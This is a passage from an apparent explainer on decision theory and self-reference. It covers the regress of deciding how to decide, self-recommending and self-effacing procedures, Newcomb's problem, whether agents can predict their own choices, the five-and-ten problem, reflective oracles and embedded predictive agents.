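If the agent thinks the test is equally likely to cost $10 or $90, testing is worth $90 on average. But the agent can pay $5 to look up the cost, then run the test only if it costs $10. This plan is worth 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 100 − 5 = $110.

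| Option | Level at which it appears | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Gamble without testing | 0 | $80 |
| Test, then choose | 1 | $90 |
| Look up the cost, then decide whether to test | 2 | $110 |

The best option changes at level 2, and it may change again, because the agent may doubt the source where it looks up the cost.

Lipman's model defines these levels precisely. D₀ is the set of acts, and S₀ describes what the agent is unsure of about them. A decision procedure is a branching plan that starts with an act or a computation and specifies another computation or an act after each possible output of a computation. D₁ contains every plan whose computations are only about S₀, including plans to act immediately. S₁ describes other things the agent may be unsure of about these plans, such as their costs. D₂ contains the plans whose computations can be about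 S₁ as well as S₀, and so on. Lipman requires only that adding options does not change what the agent thinks of existing options.

He wants to know whether this process can end with a set of options D and a description of uncertainty S, where S covers everything the agent is unsure of about the options in D, and D contains every available way of investigating S. Such a pair is a fixed point, because enlarging the set of options again would add nothing.

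### Beyond the finite levels

Let D_ω contain every option in D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on. In general, D_ω is not the fixed point. Consider a plan that runs a computation whose output could be any whole number n, then runs a computation that first becomes available at level n, and then acts. The plan uses only two computations, but it doesn't belong to any finite level, because a large enough n always requires a computation from a higher level. So D_ω leaves it out. If we add this plan and others like it, the agent may be unsure about them too, and the process starts again.

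Lipman therefore continues through the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and eventually ordinals that have uncountably many ordinals before them.

This longer sequence reaches a fixed point because each plan can draw on only a limited number of stages. Suppose that every output is a finite string of letters, and that no computation investigates uncertainty from more than countably many stages. Each path through a plan is finite, so the plan draws on at most countably many stages. A countable sequence of stages can have ω as its limit, as 1, 2, 3 and so on do, but not the first uncountable stage, because countably many countable stages have a countable limit. Every plan available at the first uncountable stage has therefore already appeared at an earlier one. Lipman proves a general version that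 allows for larger sets of outputs, which may need longer sequences.

With tighter limits, the finite levels are enough. If each computation has finitely many possible outputs and investigates finitely many levels, and each plan has a maximum number of steps, then each plan uses finitely many levels. One of these is the highest, so the plan already belongs to some Dₙ. These limits seem reasonable for a real agent with a deadline.

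Only some functions of the state can count as computations. If they all did, there would be at least as many computations as sets of states. By Cantor's argument, there are more sets of states than states, so S could not describe all the uncertainty about D. The same argument showed that no set of policies can contain every response to its own members.

### Whose fixed point is it?

Lipman concludes that an economist can consistently assume that a person with limited powers of reasoning chooses the best option in D *as that person sees it*. He thinks there is no alternative to this assumption, since nothing could explain why someone would choose an option other than the one they consider the best available. Savage's improvement to the theory need not lead to paradox.

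One objection is that this doesn't help the agent, who can't work through a transfinite sequence before deciding whether to test a number. Lipman agrees that the sequence is for the modeller and that the agent does not think it through. He also acknowledges that his theorem does not show how to construct D and takes the agent's perceptions as given, however mistaken they are. The agent also never resolves all its uncertainty, because "no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself".

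These concessions limit what the theorem can justify. An agent that wrongly believes the test costs a million dollars will take the $100, and in Lipman's model this is the best choice given the agent's perceptions. That explains the choice but does not show that the agent was reasonable to stop there.

The theorem also shows that D exists, but D may have no best member, since each procedure in an infinite set could be slightly better than the one before. Thorstad (2022) raises a similar worry in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*. If a rational agent must solve the problem at the end of the sequence, and it has no solution, then nothing the agent can do is rational. He also doubts that real people face such problems, since each level takes much more thought than the last and soon brings little extra benefit.

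### Stopping after a few steps

Holly Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asked whether there is a regress problem at all. People stop thinking about how to decide, usually quite soon. Hanti Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop. In Trammell's summary, Lin's answer is that an agent may stop once further deliberation about how to deliberate is no longer obviously better than acting. In the prime number example, the agent may look up the cost of the test without first checking the source, as long as checking isn't clearly worthwhile.

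The philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping the regress at some level by satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough. Thorstad replies that the agent still has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to examine the options, and it could deliberate about either.

Thorstad instead denies that an act is rational because the procedure behind it is. Suppose someone decides to book the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. She turns down an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and ends up with a barely satisfactory one for nearly $150. Herbert Simon and many of his successors would call the booking rational because she used a sensible procedure. Thorstad says that she searched rationally but booked irrationally. The time and effort of searching matter when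 we assess the procedure, but not when we compare the two rooms.

The regress stops being a problem if we assess each level separately. The guest has to choose a room, and perhaps also how to search for one and how to decide how to search. Each of these problems can have a best answer even if she hasn't solved the one above it. Thorstad thinks people may face only the first few, because they can't deliberate at higher levels. Even if they could deliberate at the twelfth level, the best choice there might be not to.

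This seems the right reply to someone who thinks that every rational choice must depend on another rational choice. It relies on the difference between a definition and a procedure, since a way of searching can fit the definition of the best one available even if the guest uses it out of habit. But she may still want to know when to stop thinking, and she can't always learn that from a standard that applies to her whether or not she can work out what it requires.

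### Doubts about the standard

A person who could think instantly and without effort might still face a regress, because she might not know which standard of choice is correct. Suppose an act pays $96 or nothing, with equal probability. Under one rule, the act is worth its average payoff, $48. Under a more cautious rule, it is worth the midpoint between the average and the worst payoff, $24. If she gives each rule a probability of 1/2, she must value something that is worth either $48 or $24, and she is just as unsure which rule to use for that.

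| Level | Averaging rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48.00 | $24.00 |
| 2 | $36.00 | $30.00 |
| 3 | $33.00 | $31.50 |
| 4 | $32.25 | $31.88 |

Both columns approach $32, so the agent can settle on that value without becoming certain of either rule. The example is adapted from Trammell. Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* examines Trammell's 2021 results as a possible escape from the regress. Trammell proved that the values converge if the agent gives some probability to only finitely many rules at each level and every rule meets two conditions. The rule must assign each act a number on a shared scale, and when the values from the level below differ, it must choose a value strictly between the lowest and the highest. Even then, convergence may take transfinitely many levels unless the rules meet further conditions.

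The requirement to compromise is demanding. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent confident in averaging but, at every level, gives a probability of 1 per cent to a rule that counts only the worst payoff. That rule always values the act at $0. The averaging rule's value is $48 at level 1 and falls by 1 per cent at each further level, so it is below $18 at level 100. It approaches zero, so the rule the agent almost entirely rejects ends up determining the answer. If the agent also gives some probability to a rule that counts only the best payoff, the range never narrows.

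Tarsney notes that some familiar rules don't compromise. Under one of these, My Favourite Theory, an agent who is unsure which moral theory is true should follow the most probable one. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly better for her, which she values at 1, and 20 per cent confident that it is seriously wrong, which she values at −50. My Favourite Theory recommends eating meat. A rule that averages the values recommends against it, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 50 = −9.2. If she is also unsure which of these rules to follow, she seems to need another rule to choose between them.

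Tarsney uses the regress to argue that at least one norm must apply to people whatever they believe about it. Suppose instead that every norm applied only to people who accept it. Anyone who doubted a norm would then need a higher norm that takes account of the doubt. But it is reasonable to have at least some doubt about norms at every level, so a reasonable person could never be permitted to do anything, which is absurd.

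His candidate is the enkratic principle, which says roughly that people should act on their beliefs about what they have reason to do. He takes this to mean choosing the option with the highest expected value, given how probable the agent considers each view about its reasons. The woman should therefore not eat meat, even if she is convinced that My Favourite Theory is the rational way to handle moral doubt. The regress stops because her doubts about the enkratic principle, unlike her moral doubts, do not affect what she ought to do.

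Stopping the regress there needs a justification, because a supporter of My Favourite Theory could claim the same privilege for that rule. Some philosophers give the privilege to the true moral theory, so that the woman may eat meat if doing so is in fact permissible. Tarsney answers that being rational means responding to one's beliefs about reasons for and against acts, and that a belief about which rule is rational is not such a belief. This makes his stopping point less arbitrary, though it will not persuade someone with a different view of rationality. He also has a good objection to letting people's certainty decide which norms apply to them. If being certain that an act is rationally permissible made it so, the belief would guarantee its own truth, however foolishly the person had arrived at it.

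### Procedures that put themselves first

The regress might also end at a procedure that recommends itself. An agent that uses such a procedure to choose a procedure will keep the one it has, so choosing again will change nothing. But rival procedures can all have this property. Suppose an agent can take $40 or toss a coin for $100.

| Procedure | Choice | Average payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
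| Maximise the average payoff | Toss the coin | $50 | $0 |
| Maximise the worst payoff | Take the $40 | $40 | $40 |

An agent that maximises the average payoff keeps its procedure because that procedure averages $50 and the other averages $40. An agent that maximises the worst payoff keeps its procedure because that procedure's worst payoff is $40 and the other's is $0. Each agent favours its own procedure because it compares procedures by the same measure it uses to compare acts. This makes the agent consistent but doesn't show that its measure is right.

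Even a silly procedure can choose itself. For example, a rule that always picks the alphabetically first option would pick itself over causal, evidential and functional decision theory if we named it "alphabetical choice".

### Theories that recommend believing something else

A procedure can also rank another above itself. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) discusses the self-interest theory, on which each person's ultimate aim is for his own life to go as well as possible. In one of its examples, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He promises a passing driver a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they arrive. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Both of them know that he won't pay once he is home, so the driver leaves him there. He would have been better off as someone who keeps his promises even when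 that is worse for him.

The self-interest theory therefore recommends that he become trustworthy, if he can. To do so, he might have to believe that keeping costly promises is rational, which the theory denies. Parfit imagines that the man hires a hypnotist to give him this belief and make him forget where it came from. A theory that recommends believing another theory instead is *self-effacing*.

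Parfit argues that this does not refute the self-interest theory. The man is stranded because he has a disposition that, according to the theory, he should get rid of. Similarly, if a patient dies after refusing his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate, the doctor is not to blame.

But it doesn't show that keeping the promise is rational, either. If the self-interest theory is true, the belief that it is rational to keep costly promises is false, because the two contradict each other. If the theory is false, its recommendation is no evidence for the belief.

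Acting on a motive can be irrational even when it is rational to acquire the motive and irrational to get rid of it. To get from choosing a disposition to acting on it, Gauthier's defence of constrained maximisation seems to need something like the claim that acting on such a motive must be rational. Parfit gives a counterexample based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe, and will probably kill the whole family either way. The man swallows a drug that makes him irrational for a while. When the robber tortures him, he cries, "This is agony. So please go on." Threats no longer work, and the robber's best option is to flee. It was rational to take the drug, and it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is there, but what the man does under the drug's influence is still irrational.

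### Before the predictor looks

Causal decision theory sometimes ranks another procedure above itself too, as it did for the agent about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a fresh copy. In Newcomb's problem, its advice depends on when the predictor examines the program. Suppose a causal agent can rewrite its program on Tuesday and will play Newcomb's problem twice on Friday, against different predictors. One predictor examined the program on Monday, and the other will examine it on Wednesday. Each is right 99 per cent of the time.

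Rewriting the program on Tuesday can affect a prediction made on Wednesday but not one made on Monday. Causal decision theory therefore recommends a program that takes one box if the prediction was made on Wednesday and both boxes if it was made on Monday. An agent that compares values along the diagonal would take one box in both cases.

A causal theorist can defend this advice the way Parfit defends the self-interest theory. On Tuesday, becoming an agent that takes one box has good effects. Taking one box on Friday is a separate act that loses $1,000, so the advice about Tuesday doesn't show that taking one box on Friday is rational.

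This defence works only because the two pieces of advice concern different acts. If a theory recommended taking both boxes now and also following a procedure that takes only one now, no agent could comply. Tarsney cites Adam Elga's related point that certain norms for forming beliefs "must be dogmatic with respect to their own correctness".

No procedure that takes account of consequences can always recommend adopting or keeping itself. For any such procedure, we can imagine a billionaire who pays $1 million to anyone who gives it up. If nothing else is at stake, the procedure recommends taking the money. Only a procedure that ignores the payment, such as alphabetical choice, would still recommend itself.

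A defender of functional decision theory could propose a narrower test, under which a good procedure should recommend itself whenever payoffs depend only on what agents do or would do, not on how they decide. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, but the billionaire's offer does not. On Tuesday, causal decision theory fails the test by its own measure, because it ranks itself below a program that takes one box against Wednesday's predictor. After Wednesday, both theories pass. With both predictions fixed, causal decision theory recommends a procedure that takes both boxes, and functional decision theory still recommends one that takes a single box.

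## Can an agent predict the choice it is now making?

An agent that rewrites its program on Tuesday can work out what the new program will do on Friday, much as it would for somebody else's program. It is less clear that an agent can forecast a choice while it is still making it. Isaac Levi thought it could not, and his slogan was that "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the claim:

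- Weak thesis: an agent choosing among some options does not give any of them a probability of zero or one.
- Strong thesis: the agent does not give the options any probabilities at all.

Gaifman derived the strong thesis from his ban on reasons that refer to the act of choosing. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn give their own arguments, most of which are about bets.

### Options the agent has ruled out

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) counts an act as an option only if the agent does not already fully believe that it won't perform the act. A diner who is certain that she won't order white wine is not choosing between white and red, even if the waiter would bring her either.

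Suppose that red is worth 10 to her and white is worth 6, and that she hasn't decided yet. Levi argues as follows that she should not assign probabilities to her two possible orders:

1. Someone offers her a bet that pays 1 if she orders red. She now has four options, because she can accept or refuse the bet with either wine.
2. If the bet costs c, red is worth 11 − c with the bet and 10 without it, while white is worth 6 − c with the bet and 6 without it. So she should order red and accept the bet at any price up to 1.
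3. Her probability for an event is the highest price she would pay for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. So she is certain that she will order red.
4. White is then not an option, by the weak thesis.
5. The same reasoning removes every option that is not among the best, so rules of rational choice would never tell anyone to reject an available option.

Levi thinks rules of choice should sometimes exclude an option, and he gives up the probabilities so that they can. He does not say that assigning the probabilities is contradictory. The diner could assign them and accept that she has no choice to make.

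Several replies concern step 3. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* points out that a bet can change the probability of the event it is about. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. Rabinowicz adds that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do each alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but he will not want to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. Levi answers that the diner controls both the order and the bet, so she has nothing to doubt. That is fair, but a price of 1 then reflects her control over the order, and is little evidence of how confident she was before anyone mentioned a bet.

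Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not change the agent's motives. She promises to buy or sell the bet at price c, without knowing which the other party will demand. If her probability of ordering red is r, buying is worth r − c and selling is worth c − r. One of these is negative unless c equals r, so if she judges the promise by its worst case, she will make it only if c equals r. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this uncertain about what the other party will demand, so this is a poor way to measure anyone's probabilities, but it shows that a probability for one's own act can have some connection with betting.

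Hájek objects to step 4, arguing that being certain not to do something is different from being unable to do it. He also questions the assumption, which he finds in Levi's argument, that a rational agent must be certain of choosing rationally. A rational person may doubt that she will choose rationally. Even if she has no doubts, she may need time to work out which option is rational, and until then the others remain possible as far as she knows. If she saw the answer immediately, she would have nothing to deliberate about, so the slogan should instead be that rationality crowds out deliberation.

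### Spohn's rule

Spohn proposed in 1977 that a model of a decision should not contain probabilities for the acts under deliberation. One of his arguments uses bets. Suppose act A is worth 4 less than act B. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 gains 5, so it is worth taking the bet and doing A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 gains only 2, so it is not worth taking. The price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases, so the bet's appeal depends on the gain, and no ratio of price to prize measures the agent's probability for A.

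Rabinowicz answers that the argument assumes the agent is certain to do A once it has taken the bet, which the weak thesis rules out. If we assume only that the agent will probably do A, a similar argument would rule out assigning probabilities to what it will do next week, which Levi himself allows.

Spohn also argues that the agent chooses the act it likes most, "be its probability as it may", so the probability plays no part in the choice. Some defenders of self-prediction accept this premise. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) says that act probabilities "wash out" when we calculate expected values, and that it is a fallacy to argue that one should do something because one is likely to do it. But this makes the probabilities harmless, which is not a reason to ban them. Rabinowicz asks why someone who predicted yesterday, on good evidence, that she would order red should have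 to discard the prediction when she opens the menu. He thinks it might even help her by showing which options do not deserve much thought.

Hájek adds that the ban on assigning probabilities to one's own options extends to other beliefs. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not assign a probability to going to Iraq, he may not assign one to her worrying either.

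Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, find such gaps unremarkable. An airport arrivals board displays no time while it is flipping to a new one. Similarly, a detective who is still thinking over new evidence is between opinions about the butler. Her old opinion may still be on record, but reporting it as her current one would be misleading. Liu and Price conclude that part of the dispute is about how to use the word "credence" (degree of belief).

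That seems right about wine and holidays, but in some problems the forecast affects what the acts are worth. In the half-payment offer, a₀ pays 1/2, and a₁ pays 1 if a second run of the agent's program chooses a₀. A causal agent that assigns probability q to the second run choosing a₀ values a₁ at q, so it cannot value a₁ without a value for q. Hájek makes the general point that causal decision theory needs act probabilities when the agent thinks its acts are correlated with the state of the world.

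Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as the gradual revision of such probabilities. An agent that starts with q = 0.8 finds a₁ more attractive than a₀, so it lowers q a little and calculates again. It stops at q = 1/2, where the two acts are worth the same. In this problem, small changes lead to the ratifiable policy, whereas replacing one whole act with another, as in the revision theory of rational choice, makes the guess alternate forever.

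### What an agent comparing policies may assume

Both sides allow an agent to believe conditionals such as "if I follow π, the predictor has probably foreseen it", and these are all it needs to calculate V(π, π). An agent can therefore compare policies by their values V(π, π) while obeying Spohn's rule, which the causal agent in the half-payment offer could not do.

The strong thesis does restrict how the agent may describe the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, let a be the probability that the agent takes one box and b the probability that the predictor foresaw one box. "The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time" could mean that 99 per cent of each kind of choice was foreseen correctly, or that 99 per cent of each kind of prediction came true. If the agent accepts both, then

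b = 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a)

a = 0.99b + 0.01(1 − b).

The only solution is a = b = 1/2, so the agent has committed itself to a forecast of its own choice. Rabinowicz gives the general formula, and Levi complains that discussions of Newcomb's problem bring in act probabilities this way. An agent that accepts the strong thesis can still use the first reading, which the diagonal needs.

Such an agent also must not assign a probability to the opaque box being full, since that would imply a probability for its choice. It therefore cannot reason "I am going to take one box, so the million is almost certainly there, so I may as well take both". Those who agree with Hájek allow the first two steps, so they need another way to block the third, such as functional decision theory's.

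Levi also concludes that choosing a policy that covers several stages is not equivalent to making the choices one at a time. At the first stage, the agent controls only its first act. It may predict its later acts, but they are not yet options for it.

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn, 2012), Spohn gives up his long-standing advice to take both boxes, though he remains a causal theorist. He now includes the agent's decision in the model, as a state of mind that causes the act. If the predictor responds to the same state of mind, then deciding to take one box causes both the act and the prediction. He compares this to a world where the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking, which would give people a reason not to want to smoke. But his account requires the agent to have in effect decided before the predictor looks, and people usually imagine first hearing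 about the boxes when they are standing in front of them. Spohn replies that people can discover by reflection that they were committed all along, but concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

### The five-and-ten problem

A program that can read its own code may be able to prove what it will do, and this can lead it to make an absurd choice. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Let A be the number on the bill it takes and U the number of dollars it ends up with. In this world U is always equal to A, and the agent has the code of both the world and itself. Its program is:

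The agent looks for a proof that "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. If the search ends without one, the agent takes the $10.

This looks like a cautious rule, since the agent takes the smaller bill only if it can prove that doing so is better. One would expect it to find no such proof. But let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". In ordinary logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so whether P is true depends on what the agent does:

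| The agent takes | "If A = 5 then U = 5" | "If A = 10 then U = 0" | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | True, since U = 5 | True, since A is not 10 | True |
| $10 | True, since A is not 5 | False, since U = 10 | False |

Löb's theorem, which made two FairBots cooperate, also makes the agent take the $5. As before, S is the formal system in which the agent searches for proofs, and □P means that S proves P.

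1. Suppose □P.
2. The agent finds a proof of P, or another proof that favours the $5, so it takes the $5 and A = 5.
3. The world pays what the agent took, so U = 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Since A = 5, "A = 10" is false. This is where "if A = 10 then U = 0" becomes true, and it does so vacuously, because its "if" part is false. The $10 bill is still worth $10.
5. Both halves of P are true. So if □P, then P.
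6. Steps 1 to 5 only trace what two known programs do, so S can carry them out too. S therefore proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

When the agent's proof search is limited in length, the argument needs the bounded version of Löb's theorem, and the search has to be long enough to reach the proof. Searching for longer therefore makes the problem worse. The agent never believes anything false. It has proved that if it takes the $10 it gets nothing, and this conditional is true because the agent doesn't take the $10.

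The result depends on the agent taking the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. It could instead search for proofs about what both acts pay, starting with the shortest, and take whichever act pays more according to the first one it finds. It would then take the $10, because there is a very short proof that each bill is worth its face value. But if the world is hard to predict, that proof becomes long. The misleading proof hardly grows, since it uses few details about the world, and the agent may find it first. A little uncertainty does not help much either, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can apply the same reasoning to that 95 per cent.

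### Acting against any proof

One remedy, known as "playing chicken with the universe", is to add a rule at the start of the program. For each act, the agent looks for a proof that it will not perform that act. If it finds one, it performs the act immediately.

If S is consistent, the agent never finds a proof in S that it will not take the $10. If it found one, it would take the $10, and S could prove this from the program's steps. S would then prove both that the agent takes the $10 and that it does not.

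This rule breaks the derivation at step 2. A proof of P can be extended in a few lines to a proof that the agent does not take the $10, because S also proves that taking the $10 bill pays $10. The agent would find the longer proof in its first search and take the $10, so a proof of P no longer leads it to take the $5. In effect, the rule makes the program satisfy Levi's weak thesis, since no act can become provably impossible while the agent is still choosing.

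For this to work, the first search has to cover longer proofs than the second, or the second could find a misleading proof. The agent must also give up proving what it is about to do, even when such a proof would help it plan. If the axioms were inconsistent, the agent would perform the first act it proved impossible, which might be a harmful one such as stepping off a cliff. The rule also doesn't help agents that rely on probabilities and consider an act very unlikely rather than impossible.

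### Learning what the other act pays

Bounded inductive rationality, the theory behind the agent that learned to choose a₀ in the half-payment offer, replaces proofs with estimates that the agent tests. As before, the agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run, and it may keep rejecting a more promising hypothesis only if the hypothesis fails its tests. Oesterheld and colleagues define failure by a running total. Each time the agent tests the hypothesis by following it, the agent adds the reward it received minus the reward the hypothesis promised. The hypothesis fails if this total falls without limit.

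Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the five-and-ten problem, where the $5 bill gives a reward of 0.5 and the $10 bill a reward of 1, but believes that the $10 bill would bring it nothing. It takes the $5 each time and estimates its reward at 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" predicts a higher reward, so the agent has to test it. Every test gives exactly the predicted reward, so the total shortfall stays at zero and the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After that, its estimate must be at least 1. It can average a reward of 1 only by taking the $10 almost every time, so the false belief cannot last.

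The agent doesn't need to know the output of its own program before choosing, because its beliefs about its acts come from the results of earlier ones. It treats its own choice much as it would treat a remote digit of π. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a choice between 0.6 for certain and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. An agent with limited computing power that cannot predict such digits better than chance can learn from many choices of this kind that they average about 1/2, and then take the 0.6.

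The theory avoids impossible suppositions by leaving undefined what the agent would have received for an act it did not take. However, its guarantees hold only in the long run, so an agent facing the five-and-ten problem for the first time could take the $5 and still satisfy the theory. The agent also loses some reward whenever it tests a wrong hypothesis. And the theory covers only the reward for the present choice, so it does not help an agent whose act now affects what it can do later.

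### Oracles that sometimes toss a coin

Two programs that predict each other face a similar problem. Matching pennies has no stable pair of definite choices, so two deterministic programs playing it cannot both predict each other and give the best reply, even if they can read each other's code. Giving both a halting oracle doesn't help, because it answers questions about ordinary programs, not about programs that consult it.

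*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. A query consists of a program M, which always halts and returns 0 or 1, and a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability that M returns 1 is greater than p, and no if it is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

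Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M returns 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answered yes, M would always return 0, and if it always answered no, M would always return 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, M returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability equals the threshold. If the threshold were 0.7, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.3.

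By the existence theorem, some oracle meets these conditions for all queries at once. Fallenstein and colleagues use a game to prove this for a finite list of queries, where programs on the list consult the oracle only about that list and only a limited number of times. Each query has a player who chooses yes or no. Choosing no gives the player utility p, and choosing yes gives utility equal to the probability that M returns 1, so the correct answer gives the higher utility and the player is indifferent only when the two are equal. M's behaviour depends on the oracle's answers, and therefore on the players' choices. Additional players make independent copies of each player's random choice, in case a program makes the same query twice. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise, and the oracle answers each query using the equilibrium probabilities of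 that query's player. The general proof looks for a fixed point of the rule that takes any oracle to the oracles that would answer correctly about programs using it. As with ratifiable policies, a fixed point is possible because mixtures are allowed at a tie.

An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two acts with expected values u₀ and u₁, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2, which is true exactly when u₁ is greater than u₀. If the $5 bill is worth 0.5 and the $10 bill is worth 1, the probability is 0.75, so the agent takes the $10. In the half-payment offer with a second run, u₀ is 1/2 and u₁ is q, and the only consistent solution is for the oracle to make the agent choose each act half the time.

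The agent gets the five-and-ten problem right because the programmer has specified what each act would lead to. Its world model is a program that takes the act as input, so it never has to infer the effect of taking the $10 from a proof about its own behaviour. These agents also use causal decision theory. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium against each other, so two copies defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

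The theorem does not determine which oracle the agents will have. If M returns the oracle's answer about M with p = 1/2, the oracle can consistently answer always yes, always no, or by a fair coin flip. More generally, any Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so when the players have several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one they play. The theorem also does not provide a program that computes the oracle's answers. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answers until they are right, but there is no general way to tell when it has finished.

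### Agents inside the world they predict

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues) develops agents that use hypotheses, called universes, to predict their own acts as well as their observations. An agent weights each universe and revises the weights after every act and every observation. The weighted average over the universes gives the agent a self-model, which is its probability for its next act given the history, and an environment model, which is its probability for the next observation given the history and that act.

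The combined prediction appears on both sides of the equations for updating it. The equations are not circular, because the right-hand side always refers to a shorter history, just as the factorial of a number is defined using the factorial of a smaller number.

Suppose such an agent is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and considers three universes. In the first, with weight 0.2, both players cooperate. In the second, with weight 0.7, both defect. In the third, with weight 0.1, each player tosses a separate coin. The agent therefore expects to cooperate with probability 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. If it cooperates, the probability that the other player does too is 0.225/0.25 = 0.9, so cooperating is worth 1.8. If it defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.025/0.75, or about 0.03, so defecting is worth about 1.07. The agent cooperates, although it thought it probably wouldn't. As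 the defenders of self-prediction had said, its forecast did not count for or against either act.

A single universe in which everything happens at random is enough to give every act the nonzero probability that this calculation needs, but the resulting estimates can still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the five-and-ten problem and gives a weight of 0.99 to a universe where both bills are genuine and it always takes the $5. The remaining 0.01 goes to a universe where it chooses at random and the $10 bill is a worthless forgery. Taking the $10 would prove that it was in the second universe, so it expects to gain nothing by taking it and takes the $5 instead. Each time it does this, it grows more confident in the first universe, which is the true one, but it never learns what the $10 is worth.

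This agent's hypotheses include the true universe, a condition that Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of truth and need for accurate prediction. The agent's predictions therefore become accurate about what actually happens, but not necessarily about acts it never performs. For this reason, the main theorem shows only that agents approach a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is nearly the best by its own beliefs. Further conditions are needed for agents to reach an equilibrium where their policies are best given how the agents are really related.

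When agents predict each other, it is hard to ensure even that each agent gives the truth a nonzero prior probability, a condition called a "grain of truth". Hutter's AIXI considers all computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. Adding the second agent to the first agent's list of hypotheses changes what the first agent does, so the second agent's list now lacks the first, and so on. The agents need a fixed point, which is a list that already contains the best agents that use it.

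Reflective oracles provide such a list, because the programs that consult an oracle can include agents that reason about such programs. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this to solve the problem for agents that do not include themselves in the world. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor, returns to the problem and also covers Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future acts using a model separate from its model of the world. Meulemans and colleagues extend the solution to agents whose universes include them, and prove that there is also a universal predictor that can reason about programs that use it.

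Without such a device, an agent's model of itself can leave out its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter studied an agent that applies Solomonoff induction, a standard ideal method of prediction, to its actions and observations jointly. The agent's behaviour is too complex to be among its hypotheses, so it fails to learn from some sequences.

### Self-models without omniscience

A program can contain its own text, by Kleene's theorem, and an agent can update a model of itself one step at a time. So a self-model does not by itself make the definition of a choice ill-founded. A problem arises when the model must be right about the present choice before the agent makes it, and the agent must also act on the model's forecast. No program can meet both requirements in the half-payment offer, where any definite forecast makes the other act better. A correct forecast causes no problem when the best act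 is the same whatever the forecast, as with two genuine bills.

Giving up omniscience removes that contradiction, and "the best policy" still has a meaning because a₀ is still the better of the two acts on the diagonal. But it does not solve the five-and-ten problem. The agent in that problem does not know at the start what it will do, and everything it proves is true. Its mistake is to treat "if I take the $10, I get nothing" as a reason to take the $5, when the statement is true only because it takes the $5. Gaifman's acyclicity principle forbids this kind of reason, because the agent cannot restate it without referring to its own choice. The agent could instead compare what the two bills are worth, but only if it can find out what taking the $10 would lead to in a way that does not depend on whether it takes the $10.

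## How should an agent treat its own later choices when it picks a policy?

A policy can cover acts far in the future, and when the time comes the agent may prefer to do something else. Suppose someone offers a former smoker a cigarette at a party. Tonight she would most like to smoke one cigarette and then stop. But it would bring back her craving, and tomorrow she would rather keep smoking.

| Outcome | Value by tonight's preferences | Value by tomorrow's preferences, if she smokes tonight |
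|---|---|---|
| Refuse the cigarette | 6 | |
| Smoke one, then stop | 10 | 3 |
| Smoke one, then carry on | 0 | 8 |

A naive planner picks the plan that looks best now and ignores that she may later choose otherwise. She smokes tonight, intending to stop tomorrow. Tomorrow she values continuing at 8 and stopping at 3, so she continues and ends up with the outcome that she values at 0 tonight.

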